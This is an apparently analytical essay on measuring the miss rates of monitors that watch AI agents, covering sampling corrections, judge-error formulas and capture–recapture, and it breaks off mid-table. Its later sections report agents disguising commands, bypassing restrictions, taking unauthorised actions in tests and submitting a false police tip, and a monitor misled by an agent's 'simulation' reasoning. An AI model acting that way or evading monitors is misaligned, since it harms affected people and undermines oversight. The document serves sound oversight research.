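*Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* (Favro, 2023) describes a patent case in which the company Deal Genius ran an elusion test. Its reviewers read 2,397 documents left over after its search and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. Parties sometimes agree to stop searching if the rate is below a benchmark such as 2%.

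But there were 662,502 leftover documents by the time of the order, so Favro estimated that about 530 relevant ones remained. The search under review had produced only 54, or about 9% of the relevant documents if that estimate was right. The sample contained only two relevant documents, so the number remaining could be from about 70 to 2,000, and the detection rate from 45% to 3%.

The opposing side then proposed one more search term, which found 28 further documents, all relevant. None of these had been in the sample, which Favro saw as a reason to doubt the test. But chance is enough to explain their absence. The random sample was so small that it had an 89% probability of missing all 28.

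Favro ordered Deal Genius to review the results of another search term, which matched only 18 unique documents. When a sample suggests that problems remain, a targeted search may find them with much less reading than further random sampling. But it can't show how many are left, because it finds only what its terms describe.

### Reading more where problems are likelier

Most readings in a random sample go to transcripts that almost certainly contain nothing. Reviewers can do better if the monitor gives each transcript a suspicion score, or if some other signal suggests where problems are. They read more of the suspicious transcripts and then correct for having done so, by counting each problem they find as one divided by its transcript's chance of selection:

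estimated misses = sum, over the problems found, of (1 ÷ chance of selection)

Suppose 10,000 of the unflagged transcripts scored just below the monitor's threshold. Reviewers read 2,000 of these and 1,000 of the other 988,900, all chosen at random. Each transcript in the first group had a one in five chance of being read, so each miss found there counts as five. If reviewers find 20, they estimate 100 misses in that group. A simple random sample of 3,000 from all the unflagged transcripts would probably have contained none of those 100.

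Dividing cases into groups and sampling each at its own rate is called stratified sampling. *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* works through an example with 500,000 documents, of which 5,000 are relevant. A search retrieves 5,000 documents, half of them relevant, so it finds half of the relevant ones. Reviewers have time for 2,400 readings and want to estimate the total number of relevant documents:

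| How the 2,400 readings are divided | Range containing 95% of estimates |
|---|---|
| At random across all documents | 3,172 to 7,190 |
| 1% to retrieved documents | 3,352 to 6,730 |
| 10% to retrieved documents | 3,583 to 6,622 |
| 50% to retrieved documents | 3,275 to 7,144 |

If 10% of the documents read come from the retrieved set, reading about 1,360 documents would give the same accuracy as reading 2,400 chosen at random. If 50% come from the retrieved set, almost all of that gain disappears, because too few readings are left for the 495,000 unretrieved documents.

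Forgetting the weights can make a monitor look much better than it is. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, used language models to scan transcripts of AI agents taking standard tests, looking for four kinds of flaw in the tests themselves. Since flaws were rare, the researchers aimed to check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each test. These are the results for the scanner based on GPT-5.4:

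| Flaw | Caught, among confirmed cases | Unweighted detection rate | Weighted detection rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent could see the answer | 52 of 62 | 84% | 70% (58–84%) |
| Unclear answer format | 14 of 20 | 70% | 25% (13–51%) |
| Answer easy to guess | 18 of 19 | 95% | 93% (80–100%) |
| Broken tools | 9 of 10 | 90% | 74% (42–100%) |

The second row changes most because the six misses came from a large group of transcripts of which reviewers read only a small fraction, so each miss represented many unread transcripts. Even the weighted rates may be too high, because reviewers could see the scanner's output while they graded and may have agreed with it more often as a result.

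The intervals are wide because Mohl and colleagues found only 10 to 62 confirmed cases of each flaw, fewer than the 100 or so they wanted. They calculate that finding 100 cases by reading transcripts at random would take about 1,000 transcripts at 10% prevalence and about 100,000 at 0.1%.

### When the misses have low scores

Weighted sampling saves work only if the score is higher for missed problems than for acceptable transcripts. A monitor's own score may not meet this condition, because the worst misses are those the monitor rated as harmless.

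Suppose that, besides the 100 misses just below the threshold, another 100 are scattered among the 988,900 low-scoring transcripts. Reviewers who read 1,000 of those transcripts have about a 90% chance of finding no misses there, in which case they estimate about 100 in total. Otherwise they usually find one, which counts as 989 because they read one in every 989 transcripts, and they estimate about 1,100. The estimates would average the correct 200 over many repeats, but any single estimate is unlikely to be close to it.

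The usual margin of error can hide this problem. *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* points out that a common formula gives a standard error of zero for a group in which reviewers found nothing, however few cases they read. The rule of three gives a more realistic upper limit. If reviewers read 1,000 low-scoring transcripts and find no misses, up to about 3,000 misses could remain in that group, three times as many as after a simple random sample of 3,000 that also found none.

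A company that suspects its monitor has blind spots should therefore make low-scoring transcripts a substantial share of those it reviews, or choose cases using a signal that doesn't come from the monitor. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) combines sampling from fixed groups with unequal chances of selection inside each group. Under mild conditions, the combination gives a smaller average squared error than either method alone.

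### How Pinterest samples for harmful content

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a weighted sampling system that has run daily at the image-sharing platform Pinterest for over a year. The system estimates the share of views that went to content breaking a given policy. Users had already seen this content, so the estimate mostly reflects what moderation missed or had not yet removed.

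Each item's chance of selection is proportional to this weight:

weight = views × (risk score^γ + ε)

The risk score comes from Pinterest's existing safety models. The exponent γ controls how strongly the sample favours risky items, and Pinterest normally sets it to 1. The small constant ε gives even the safest-looking items some chance of selection. In typical set-ups, a language model labels 10,000 to 100,000 sampled items a day for each policy area, and the system then reweights the results.

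At the same labelling cost, sampling by both risk score and views made violations 6 to 11 times more common in the sample than sampling by views alone. Pinterest can detect week-to-week changes of about 5% to 6.5% in the level of violations. Dobi and colleagues do not publish the levels.

They also simulated 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violations, to see how strongly the sample should favour high scores. Raising γ from 0 to 1 made the confidence interval 46% narrower, and raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by about another 15%. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sampled items were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 because a few low-scoring items had such large weights that they dominated the estimate. The 10,000 labels then gave only about as much precision as 100 equally weighted ones.

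Dobi and colleagues then made the risk score less accurate. The average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth, while the interval widened by 27% with moderate damage to the score and by 63% with severe damage. This is reassuring for cases where a score slowly goes out of date. But even the severely damaged score averaged 0.50 for violations and 0.29 for other items, so the simulation did not include violations that look entirely harmless.

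### Correcting for unequal checking

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction for verification bias in 1983. It applies when reviewers check most of the flagged cases but only some of the unflagged ones. The correction scales the results from the reviewed cases in each group up to the size of the whole group before calculating rates.

Suppose reviewers check all 1,100 flags and a random 1% of the unflagged transcripts:

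| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| All transcripts | 1,100 | 998,900 |
| Checked | 1,100 | 9,989 |
| Problems among those checked | 100 | 2 |
| Estimated problems in the whole group | 100 | 200 |

The checked transcripts alone give a detection rate of 100 ÷ 102, or 98%. The corrected rate is 100 ÷ 300, or 33%. The correction also raises specificity from 91% to 99.9%. With only two misses found, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 81%.

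The correction assumes that, within each group, a transcript's chance of being checked doesn't depend on whether it contains a problem. If reviewers chose some unflagged transcripts because employees had complained about them, each problem found there would represent fewer than 100 among all unflagged transcripts, and the correction would overestimate the misses. If reviewers avoided very long transcripts, where monitors miss more, the correction would probably underestimate the misses.

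Reviewers can relax the assumption by recording why they chose each transcript. Transcripts with complaints then form their own group, with its own weight. Mohl and colleagues weight their results on the same principle, using a separate pair of groups for each test.

### Working back from the number of flags

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen described another correction, which estimates prevalence from the share of cases a test flags. It doesn't require checking those cases, but the test's error rates must be known from elsewhere. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the derivation for language models used as judges.

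Let π be the true prevalence, H the detection rate and S the specificity. A monitor flags a share H of the problems and a share 1 − S of the acceptable cases, so the share it flags overall, the apparent prevalence A, is

A = Hπ + (1 − S)(1 − π)

Collecting the terms that contain π gives

A = (1 − S) + (H + S − 1)π

and therefore

π = (A + S − 1) ÷ (H + S − 1)

The monitor in the first example flagged 0.11% of transcripts. With a detection rate of 91% and a specificity of 99.9%, the formula gives a prevalence of 0.011%, or 110 problems in a million transcripts. But a tiny error in the specificity changes the answer completely:

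| Assumed specificity | Estimated problems in a million transcripts |
|---|---|
| 99.89% | 0 |
| 99.90% | 110 |
| 99.95% | 660 |
| 100% | 1,209 |

A tester would need a very large set of transcripts known to be clean to tell the two middle rows apart. Even with 10,000, the monitor would raise about ten false alarms in one case and five in the other, and chance could easily produce that difference. A company that checks every flag can avoid this problem by dividing its confirmed hits by the detection rate, as in the section on planted faults.

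With a less accurate judge, the formula stops working below a much higher measured rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula to estimate how often pairs of reviews were similar. Its classifier had wrongly labeled 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs (3.2%) as similar, so the paper set the estimate to zero whenever the classifier labeled less than 3.2% of pairs as similar. Because the test included only 94 dissimilar pairs, the classifier's true false-alarm rate could have been anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%.

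A monitor that never flags anything has a detection rate of 0 and a specificity of 1, so the formula becomes 0 ÷ 0 and every possible prevalence fits the evidence equally well. The ordering agent's automatic gate was such a monitor. Inserting a detection rate measured on other conversations doesn't help because, as *Catching One in Five* points out, the formula then gives an estimate of zero or less.

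If such a gate flagged 10% of conversations and caught 18% to 22% of defects, the true prevalence of defects would be between 29% and 56%. The range is wide mainly because nobody had measured the gate's specificity, so the study varied it from 95% to 100%. For a silent gate, the only way to estimate prevalence is to read the conversations.

The formula also assumes that the monitor has the same error rates in real traffic as in the test. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) checked how one detector's results carried over between settings. The detector looked for sudden price movements caused by official economic announcements, and the researchers knew when the announcements were made.

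The detector's precision was 100% and 91% in two sets of dates where announcements were common. The average, about 95%, would have been a poor estimate for a third set, where only 10.5% of dates had an announcement and precision was 18%. A calculation that allowed for prevalence predicted the 18% almost exactly, but it used the third set's own detection rate, which was about 66% by the published counts, compared with 90% in the first set. Detection rates may carry over to new data better than precision does, but they still need checking.

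### When the reviewer makes mistakes

All these methods assume the reviewer's verdict is correct. When problems are rare, a reviewer who wrongly flags even a very small share of harmless cases can make the estimate far too high.

Suppose a monitor catches 100 problems and misses 100, so its true detection rate is 50%. A reviewer reads a sample of the roughly one million unflagged transcripts, catches 90% of the problems in it and wrongly reports 0.1% of the acceptable transcripts. Scaled up to all the unflagged transcripts, the reviewer's reports would include 90 real misses and about 1,000 false ones. The monitor's detection rate would appear to be about 8%.

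Dobi and colleagues make the same point about language models that label content. If 0.1% of views go to violations and the labeller has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about half of the violations it reports are false. With a detection rate of 90%, the measured prevalence is 90% too high. The team therefore writes its labelling instructions mainly to keep false alarms low. It also uses much of its checking budget on acceptable content, because measuring a very small false-alarm rate takes many acceptable cases.

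Human reviewers have false-alarm rates well above 0.1% on difficult material. In Pinterest's tests against expert labels, a majority vote of three trained reviewers had a false-alarm rate 1.9 percentage points lower than a single reviewer's in one policy area and 1.3 points lower in another, so the single reviewers' rates must have been at least 1.9% and 1.3%. The test sets may have contained more borderline cases than normal traffic does.

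Having an expert check every problem the reviewer reports removes most of these false accusations and takes little work, because there are few reports. But it doesn't catch the problems the reviewer overlooked. Mohl and colleagues calculate how many transcripts a reviewer must read without finding a flaw to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 5% have one. A perfect reviewer needs about 60, one who catches 80% of flaws needs about 75, and one who catches half needs about 120. By the same reasoning, if a reviewer who catches half of all problems reads 3,000 unflagged transcripts and reports none, there could still be 2,000 misses per million unflagged transcripts.

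Two people labelled the same 80 conversations from the ordering agent. One reported defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, with 8 in common. In seven of the eight conversations where they disagreed, one person had missed a real defect that the other caught.

The prevalence effect will probably add to these errors, and the problems left in the pile may be unusually hard to see because the monitor has already missed them. A company can measure its reviewers' accuracy by mixing planted cases into the pile. It can also ask a more authoritative reviewer to recheck a sample. *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* notes that when organisers of a 2010 evaluation of legal search tried such rechecking, the authoritative reviewers also made errors.

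### Combining a noisy judge with a few human labels

A language model can label far more transcripts than people can, but with more errors. Several recent methods use a small set of human labels to correct a large set of model labels.

One family, called prediction-powered inference, measures how far the judge is off on cases that people have also labelled. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the formula for a version called PPI++:

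estimate = human rate on the small set + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the small set)

Suppose people find problems in 8% of 500 transcripts, and the judge flags 11% of the same 500 and 12% of another 10,000. With λ set to 1, the estimate is 8% + (12% − 11%), or 9%. The method chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge is no better than chance, λ is close to zero and the estimate is close to the human rate of 8%.

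The Rogan–Gladen formula has no such protection, because it divides by H + S − 1, which is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. Fiedler calls this quantity J. The variance of the formula's estimate grows as 1/J², so if J falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the confidence interval becomes about three times as wide.

Fiedler mainly warns against measuring a judge's error rates on one model and applying them to another. Two judges marked two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on test questions. In biology, one judge had a J of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Correcting both models' scores with the error rates measured on one of them led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. A company that calibrates its monitor on one agent and uses it to compare that agent with a newer one could similarly conclude that behaviour has improved when it has got worse.

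In Fiedler's simulations, the Rogan–Gladen estimate with shared error rates could be further from the truth than the judge's uncorrected figures. PPI++ performed much better, but it needs human labels for each model.

Sometimes a company only wants to know whether a failure rate is below some limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test for this. If the limit is α, a judge with detection rate H and false-alarm rate F would flag this share of cases at exactly the limit:

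α′ = F + (H − F) × α

With a limit of 25%, a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, α′ is 30%. For the system to pass, the judge must flag clearly less than 30% of cases. If the error rates are estimated from 100 human-labeled cases, 25 of them failures, and the judge labels another 10,000 cases, it must flag less than about 25% of them. Nearly all of the margin below 30% comes from the uncertainty of using only 100 human labels, so having the judge label more cases would hardly reduce it.

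The test is meant to pass an unsafe system at most 5% of the time. This limit is approximate and becomes more accurate with more data, but Feng and colleagues warn that it may be less accurate when failures are rare or the human-labelled set is extremely small. In their experiments, prediction-powered methods usually recognised safe systems more often than this test did. The test's advantage is that it shows what kind of errors the judge makes.

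Feng and colleagues also derive when the judge is worth using at all. With a large number of judged cases, their test beats using the human labels alone only if

(H − F)² > [α² × H(1 − H) ÷ R + (1 − α)² × F(1 − F) ÷ (1 − R)] ÷ [R(1 − R)]

where R is the true failure rate. Suppose the judge detects 90% of failures. If the true rate is 20% and the limit is 25%, the judge helps as long as its false-alarm rate is below about 11%. If the true rate is 0.1% and the limit is only just above it, the false-alarm rate must be below about 0.07%.

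Other methods try to get more information from the same number of labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adjusts which cases people label so as to shorten the confidence interval. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) fits the data under a limit on how bad the judge can be. Feng and colleagues find that known limits on a judge's error rates make their test more powerful.

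None of these methods can estimate a judge's detection rate if the transcripts that humans label contain no problems. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a random sample of 100 transcripts would include a real problem only about one time in ten. The company would have to label tens of thousands more, choose transcripts using a score that may miss the same problems as the judge, or plant faults and assume they are as hard to catch as real ones.

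## What can a second observer or a later discovery reveal?

Random sampling requires a lot of reading when problems are rare. It takes less reading to use the findings of others who have examined the same work. A second monitor, an employee who complained about an agent, or an investigator who went back to the records after an incident may reveal a problem that the first monitor missed. The overlap between two observers' findings can also help estimate how many problems both missed.

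### Estimating the total from the overlap

Ecologists use a method called capture–recapture to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably included about half of all the fish.

The same reasoning works for two monitors that read the same transcripts. Suppose monitor A finds 60 real problems, monitor B finds 50, and 30 of these are the same. A found 30 of B's 50 problems, so its detection rate is probably about 60%. If A's 60 problems are 60% of the total, the total is 100. In general:

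estimated total = A's finds × B's finds ÷ finds in common

| | B found it | B missed it |
|---|---|---|
| **A found it** | 30 | 30 |
| **A missed it** | 20 | 20 (estimated) |

Together, the monitors found 80 different problems, leaving about 20 that neither found. Because of chance, the true total could be anywhere from about 84 to 115, so the number that neither found could be from about 4 to 35.

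The estimate leaves out problems in transcripts that neither monitor received. Someone must also confirm that the flagged problems are real and check which ones both monitors found, since two flags on one transcript may concern different problems. If ten of B's 50 flags were false alarms that A did not raise, the estimate should have been 80 (60 × 40 ÷ 30), not 100.

The formula also assumes that the monitors are independent, which is the hardest condition to meet. A must be no more likely to find a problem that B found than one that B missed.

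### How shared blind spots hide misses

Suppose there are 100 real problems and the monitors again find 60 and 50, but this time they have 45 in common. The estimated total falls to 67 (60 × 50 ÷ 45). The monitors have found 65 different problems, so they appear to have missed only about two, when they have missed 35.

This can happen even when the monitors have nothing in common, because some problems are hard for everyone. Suppose 50 of the 100 problems are easy and each monitor finds 90% of them, while the other 50 are hard and each monitor finds 10%. Each monitor then finds 50 problems, about 41 of which the other also finds, so the estimated total is 61. Applying the formula separately to easy and hard problems would correct this in principle, but both monitors would find the same hard problem only 0.5 times on average, which is too few for a usable estimate.

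The next table shows how the error grows with the correlation between two monitors that each find 50 of 100 problems. A correlation of 0 means that one monitor's success on a problem doesn't help predict the other's, and a correlation of 1 means that they find exactly the same problems.

| Correlation | Found by both | Estimated total | Apparent shared misses | Real shared misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
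| 0 | 25 | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.2 | 30 | 83 | 13 | 30 |
| 0.4 | 35 | 71 | 6 | 35 |
| 0.8 | 45 | 56 | Less than 1 | 45 |

Language models may be closer to the bottom of this table than to the top. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, whereas the typical range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Leaving out questions whose answers the models might have seen in training left the correlation almost unchanged. Three equally accurate forecasters provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones when their errors have a correlation of 0.77, and about as much as 2.1 when the correlation is 0.2.

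Models also get the same exam questions wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. All 15 were wrong on 1.6% of the questions. If their errors were independent and each model were right only half the time, all 15 would be wrong on about 0.003%.

When models failed a question in that test, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. This figure doesn't apply to monitors that only decide whether to flag, because two monitors that miss the same problem always give the same wrong answer. For capture–recapture, it matters only whether the monitors miss the same problems.

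*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that two models' errors are more alike if the models come from the same developer, share a base architecture or are individually accurate. A company that pairs the two most accurate monitors available may therefore get two that are unusually likely to miss the same things. None of these studies tested monitors, so the correlation between two monitors' misses could be higher or lower than the figures above.

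The formula can also give too high a total if the observers' finds overlap too little, as when one monitor specialises in deleted files and the other in falsified results. Two general-purpose language models are more likely to share blind spots, which make the estimate too low, so it is best treated as a rough minimum. An estimate of 20 shared misses is a reason for concern, but an estimate of zero is only weak evidence that there were none.

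A different kind of observer, such as the rule-based checker in Ghafouri's clinical test, should make independence more plausible.

### OpenAI's comparison with employee reports

OpenAI has used its own employees as a second observer. In March 2026 the company described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. The monitor at the time, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read everything an agent saw and did, and its written reasoning. It covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and the rest came mainly from custom or local set-ups. The system sent more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

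The monitor caught agents disguising commands, calling other copies of themselves to get around restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI thought the agents were generally too eager to complete their tasks. It had not detected any real cases of sabotage, scheming (secretly pursuing other goals) or sandbagging (deliberately performing badly).

The monitor flagged every problem that employees reported independently, and some that they had not reported. But OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure how often the monitor missed problems in open-ended traffic.

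One strength of the employee comparison is that it uses real problems, whereas planted faults may not resemble them. Employees may also notice a problem from its effects, such as a missing file, without reading the transcript, so they need not share the monitor's blind spots. Finally, the monitor could have failed this test, since an employee's report of even one real problem it hadn't flagged would have revealed a miss.

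As with planted faults, a perfect record is stronger evidence when it covers more cases. A monitor that flagged 10 out of 10 reported problems could still miss 26% of problems of that kind.

The main objection to using employee reports for capture–recapture is that employees may report only obvious problems. Suppose agents cause 1,000 problems, of which 100 are obvious and 900 are subtle. The monitor catches all the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, 190 in total. Employees report 20 problems, all of them obvious. The monitor also catches all 20, so capture–recapture estimates that there are 190 problems (190 × 20 ÷ 20) and no misses. In fact, the monitor misses 810 problems, and its detection rate is 19%.

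The comparison may therefore be more useful for measuring how much employees miss. In this example, they reported only 20 of the 190 problems that the monitor caught, or 11%. A company with a similar result should not rely on employees to notice when its monitor fails.

Employee reports also don't test whether the monitor would catch an agent that was trying to evade it. An OpenAI researcher replied that current models reveal a lot in their written reasoning, so a monitor would probably see an agent planning to evade it. The researcher also said testing the monitor with deliberate attacks was a high priority. The argument about written reasoning assumes that a monitor won't be misled by the reasoning it reads. An incident at Anthropic, described below, gives a reason to doubt this.

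OpenAI runs several monitors, including older models, over each transcript. This should catch some problems that one monitor would miss. But if all these models come from OpenAI, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between models from different developers.

The coverage figure applies only to coding traffic. Neither a better monitor nor a second one reading the same traffic would have covered the tests behind the Hugging Face incident that July.

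### Re-reading a set of test runs after an alert

After an incident, investigators know what to look for and can search old transcripts for more cases. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did this in the summer of 2026.

AISI's *Incident Report* says its security team received an alert on 28 July about unusual data leaving a test system. An agent taking a cybersecurity test had tried to get malicious code into a public software project. AISI stopped the related tests within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general security monitoring, and AISI had no monitor designed to watch these tests as they ran.

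AISI then reviewed all 122 runs of the test, using automated scans and expert readers. It found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Because AISI reviewed every run, it could calculate the rate of affected runs (10 in 122, or about 8%), which a list of reported incidents cannot provide. There was only one alert, and investigating just the run behind it would have missed most of the affected runs.

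The rate doesn't transfer easily to other settings. AISI had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safeguards, and errors in the instructions sometimes made the agents believe that the test had no permitted solution. The 19 actions also provide much less evidence than 19 unrelated failures would, because most came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

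The review also can't prove that the other 112 runs were clean, since the scans and experts may have missed something. AISI is now checking its past tests for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time.

### When the look-back misses something too

In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed its models could have reached the internet. Until then, it had generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts after the fact. This first look-back found three incidents of unauthorised access to real systems but missed another incident.

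But the search had missed a set of transcripts of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering records for METR to investigate. They included a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

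The wider search found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring, but four cases make a weak test. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. The search also covered only one kind of problem, so the first scan would probably have missed an agent that falsified a result without using the internet.

Claude was also reviewing the work of other Claude models, so the reviewer and the agents may have shared blind spots. Anthropic found a related weakness when it tested its newer monitors on the first three incidents. Offline monitors that read the agents' reasoning would have caught two of them but missed the one that worried Anthropic most, which involved Mythos 5. The agent had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this and judged that its actions did no real harm.

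Investigators can also change their minds about what kind of failure they have found. In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because the models' reasoning referred to a simulation. By September, after further experiments, it had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. A count of incidents by cause would have changed between the two reports, although the transcripts were the same. Knowing the outcome can also make warning signs look more obvious than they were, as when people review the earlier mammograms of women who later had cancer.

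In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described a wider range of less serious cases. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw, worked around access restrictions and limits on its own tools, and submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. The report covers the cases Anthropic had identified so far, so it doesn't establish how common these failures are.

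### Why the delay before discovery matters

In one of these cases, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, falsely suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip ended up in the site's spam records, and the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them.

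*Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports both when Anthropic discovered the problem and when it told the police. Claude submitted the tip on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable. Nearly 90% of that delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip, so faster reporting alone would have shortened it only slightly.

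The delays in the recent incidents varied widely:

| Incident | Time to discovery | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions in AISI's tests | Up to 3 days | A network security alert |
| False police tip | 72 days | An internal review at Anthropic |
| January incident at Anthropic | About 7 months | Gathering transcripts for METR |

The case that set off a security alert had the shortest delay. The false tip caused no visible damage, and nobody who received it complained. Problems with few visible effects probably take longer to discover, but three cases are too few to establish this.

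A company can use the delay to estimate how many incidents it has yet to discover. If incidents happen at a steady rate,

undiscovered incidents at any time = incidents per month × average months to discovery

With two incidents a month and an average discovery delay of three months, about six incidents are undiscovered at any time, not counting those that no one ever discovers.

The delay also tends to make recent months look safer than earlier ones, because investigators have had less time to find their incidents. Suppose a company usually finds 40% of incidents within a month of their occurrence. If it has found two incidents that happened last month, it can correct for the delay by dividing two by 0.4, so the real number is probably about five.

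The average delay can mislead, however, because it leaves out every incident that nobody has found. It can also rise when detection improves. Anthropic's wider investigation found an old incident, which helped the company but added a seven-month delay to its record. A company that deletes transcripts after six months could not find such an incident by re-reading them, so its average delay might look shorter.

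It is more informative to group incidents by the month they happened and report the share found within a fixed period, such as 30 days. Even this share will be too high at first and will fall if investigators later find more old incidents.

Planted cases avoid the problem because the testers know about every one, including those nobody has found yet. This is an advantage of GovAI's proposal that companies publish how long they take to detect synthetic attacks. If a tester plants 20 attacks and staff find 12 within a week, the median delay is less than a week, even if staff never find the other eight. An average of the 12 successes would leave out those eight, so the company should also report how many attacks nobody found.

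## What reduces misses, and what does it cost?

A company that knows why its monitor misses problems can choose a remedy for that cause. Most remedies add false alarms, computing costs or reading time, and false alarms are a much greater burden when real problems are rare.

| Why problems go unreported | Remedy | Where researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold is too high | Lower it, using labelled problems | AI scoring of mathematical solutions |
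| The monitor lacks evidence | Add records, tool responses or a second run | AI judges in simulated services |
| The monitor checks the wrong thing | Name the check, or write a rule for it | AI judges in simulated services |
| The report gets lost | Change the headings, instructions or escalation rule | AI assistants told to report (instructions only) |
| Several monitors share a blind spot | Add a different kind of monitor | AI judges with a rule-based checker |
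| Human reviewers overlook problems | Planted cases and balanced feedback | People searching images, not transcripts |

### Choosing a threshold from labelled cases

If a monitor gives most problems higher suspicion scores than acceptable work but flags too few of them, its owner can lower the threshold. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use a method called risk control to choose a threshold that keeps the expected miss rate below a target, ε. In terms of suspicion scores, it works like this:

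1. Collect cases that people have labelled, and keep the n cases that contain a real problem.
2. Run the monitor on them and record the highest score that each case reaches.
3. For each possible threshold, count the number of problems, m, that the monitor would miss.
4. Choose the highest threshold at which (m + 1) ÷ (n + 1) is no more than ε.

The extra 1 allows for the next case, which might be a miss. With 99 labelled problems and a target of 10%, the monitor may miss up to nine of them. A target of 1% needs at least 99 labelled problems, and the monitor must catch them all.

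This guarantee holds on average over all the sets of labelled cases a company might have collected, so an unlucky set can still produce a bad threshold. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that requires an upper confidence limit on the miss rate to be below the target. With 99 problems, a 10% target and 95% confidence, an exact limit would allow only four misses instead of nine.

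They tested both versions on math solutions written by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and by a small Mistral model, which solved 26%. Another model scored each step. The miss rate stayed within the target, but low targets produced many false alarms, especially on Claude's solutions.

Risk control can't make the scores more informative. In a related test on the Mistral solutions, Schirmer and colleagues limited false alarms to about 30%. The separate scoring model then caught over 90% of wrong solutions. When they used the Mistral model's own confidence in its words as the score, they caught only about half.

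The guarantee also assumes that the labelled cases resemble those in deployment. For the miss rate, only the problems have to match, both in kind and in how hard they are to catch. The proportion of cases with problems can differ, because acceptable cases don't enter the calculation. For example, half the labelled cases can contain problems even if only one in a thousand real transcripts does.

Planted faults and confirmed flags from the same monitor are convenient sources of labelled problems, but they may fail this condition. If planted faults are too easy to detect, the method will set a threshold that is too high for real faults. Confirmed flags are worse because they all scored above the current threshold, so a company that used only those would conclude that its monitor missed nothing.

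A threshold can also stop working when agents take on new tasks. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested detectors of hijacked agents, which follow instructions that an attacker has planted in something they read. The researchers set one detector's threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in its training data. It also caught 80% of new attacks in the areas it had trained on, but only 35% in banking and 62% in email when its training left out those areas.

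### Why a lower threshold is expensive when problems are rare

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of problems and raises false alarms on 5% of acceptable transcripts. The table shows the results for a million transcripts.

| Prevalence | Real problems flagged | False alarms | Flags per real problem caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90,000 | 45,000 | 1.5 | 67% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 6.5 | 15% |
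| 0.1% | 900 | 49,950 | about 56 | 1.8% |

These averages understate how many false alarms a lower threshold adds. Monitor A, from the section on thresholds, catches 70% of problems at a 1% false alarm rate, or 89% at a 5% rate. At 0.1% prevalence, the lower threshold catches 190 more problems in a million transcripts and raises about 40,000 more false alarms, or about 210 for each extra problem.

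Published tests can hide this cost because they contain so many problems. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of such detectors and found that attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. They then calculated how a statistical model of their own and AlignmentCheck, a publicly released AI monitor that they ran on two different language models, would perform if 2% of sessions, or 20 in every 1,000, contained an attack:

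| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision | Alerts per 1,000 sessions |
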